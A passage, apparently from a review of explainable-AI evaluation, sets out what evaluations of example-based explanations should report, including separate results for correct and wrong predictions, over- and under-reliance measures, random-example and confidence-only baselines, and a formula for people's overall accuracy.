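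Some attribution errors matter less for payments than for explanations. If a method overestimates a document's contribution to one output and underestimates it for another, the errors may cancel over thousands of outputs. A consistent bias, such as a preference for short sentences, would not cancel.

### What an evaluation should report

Because the criteria conflict and their importance depends on the purpose, an evaluation should report each one separately and say how it was measured, because a measure's name may not match the criterion it tests. For example, Schoenegger and Roth's selection relevance score compares gradients, so in the terms used here it is closer to fidelity than to relevance.

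Results for correct and wrong predictions should also be separate. The simplest figures are the share of correct predictions that people accept and the share of wrong ones that they reject. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) uses a more precise version, in which people must answer before they see the AI's prediction. It counts only the cases where their answer differs from the AI's, which leaves out those where they would have agreed with it anyway. Over-reliance is the share of wrong predictions to which people switch, and under-reliance is the share of correct predictions to which they don't.

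Several baselines are necessary because the conclusion can depend on which one is used. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people identified wrong predictions better with examples than with highlighted features. But people shown examples were worse at relying on their own judgement when appropriate than people who saw the AI's suggestions without any explanation. Comparing only the two kinds of explanation would not have revealed this harm.

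Comparing the chosen examples with random ones shows whether the method of choosing them helps. Without a random condition, Liu and colleagues could have shown that their joint network's examples were better than the original classifier's, but not that the original classifier's were worse than random ones. The random examples should resemble the chosen ones in obvious ways. Random photographs should come from the same classes as the chosen ones. For text, Dai and colleagues matched random sentences to the influential ones by length and word frequency.

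The model's confidence alone is the other essential baseline for error prediction, both in tests of programs and in experiments with people. An experiment with people needs a group that sees the model's prediction and confidence but no examples.

The studies in this section only partly meet these standards. Nguyen, Chen and colleagues report results separately for correct and wrong predictions, but they had no group that saw random examples and none that saw confidence alone. Ford and Keane split their correctness ratings this way but not their accuracy figures. Liu and colleagues include random examples but don't report separately on the cases that the classifier got wrong.

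An evaluation should also state the model's normal error rate and the share of test items it got wrong. If a is the share of correct predictions that people accept, r is the share of wrong ones that they reject, and e is the error rate, people's overall accuracy is a(1 − e) + re. Readers can estimate this accuracy for their own model by using its error rate as e, although a and r may change with that rate.
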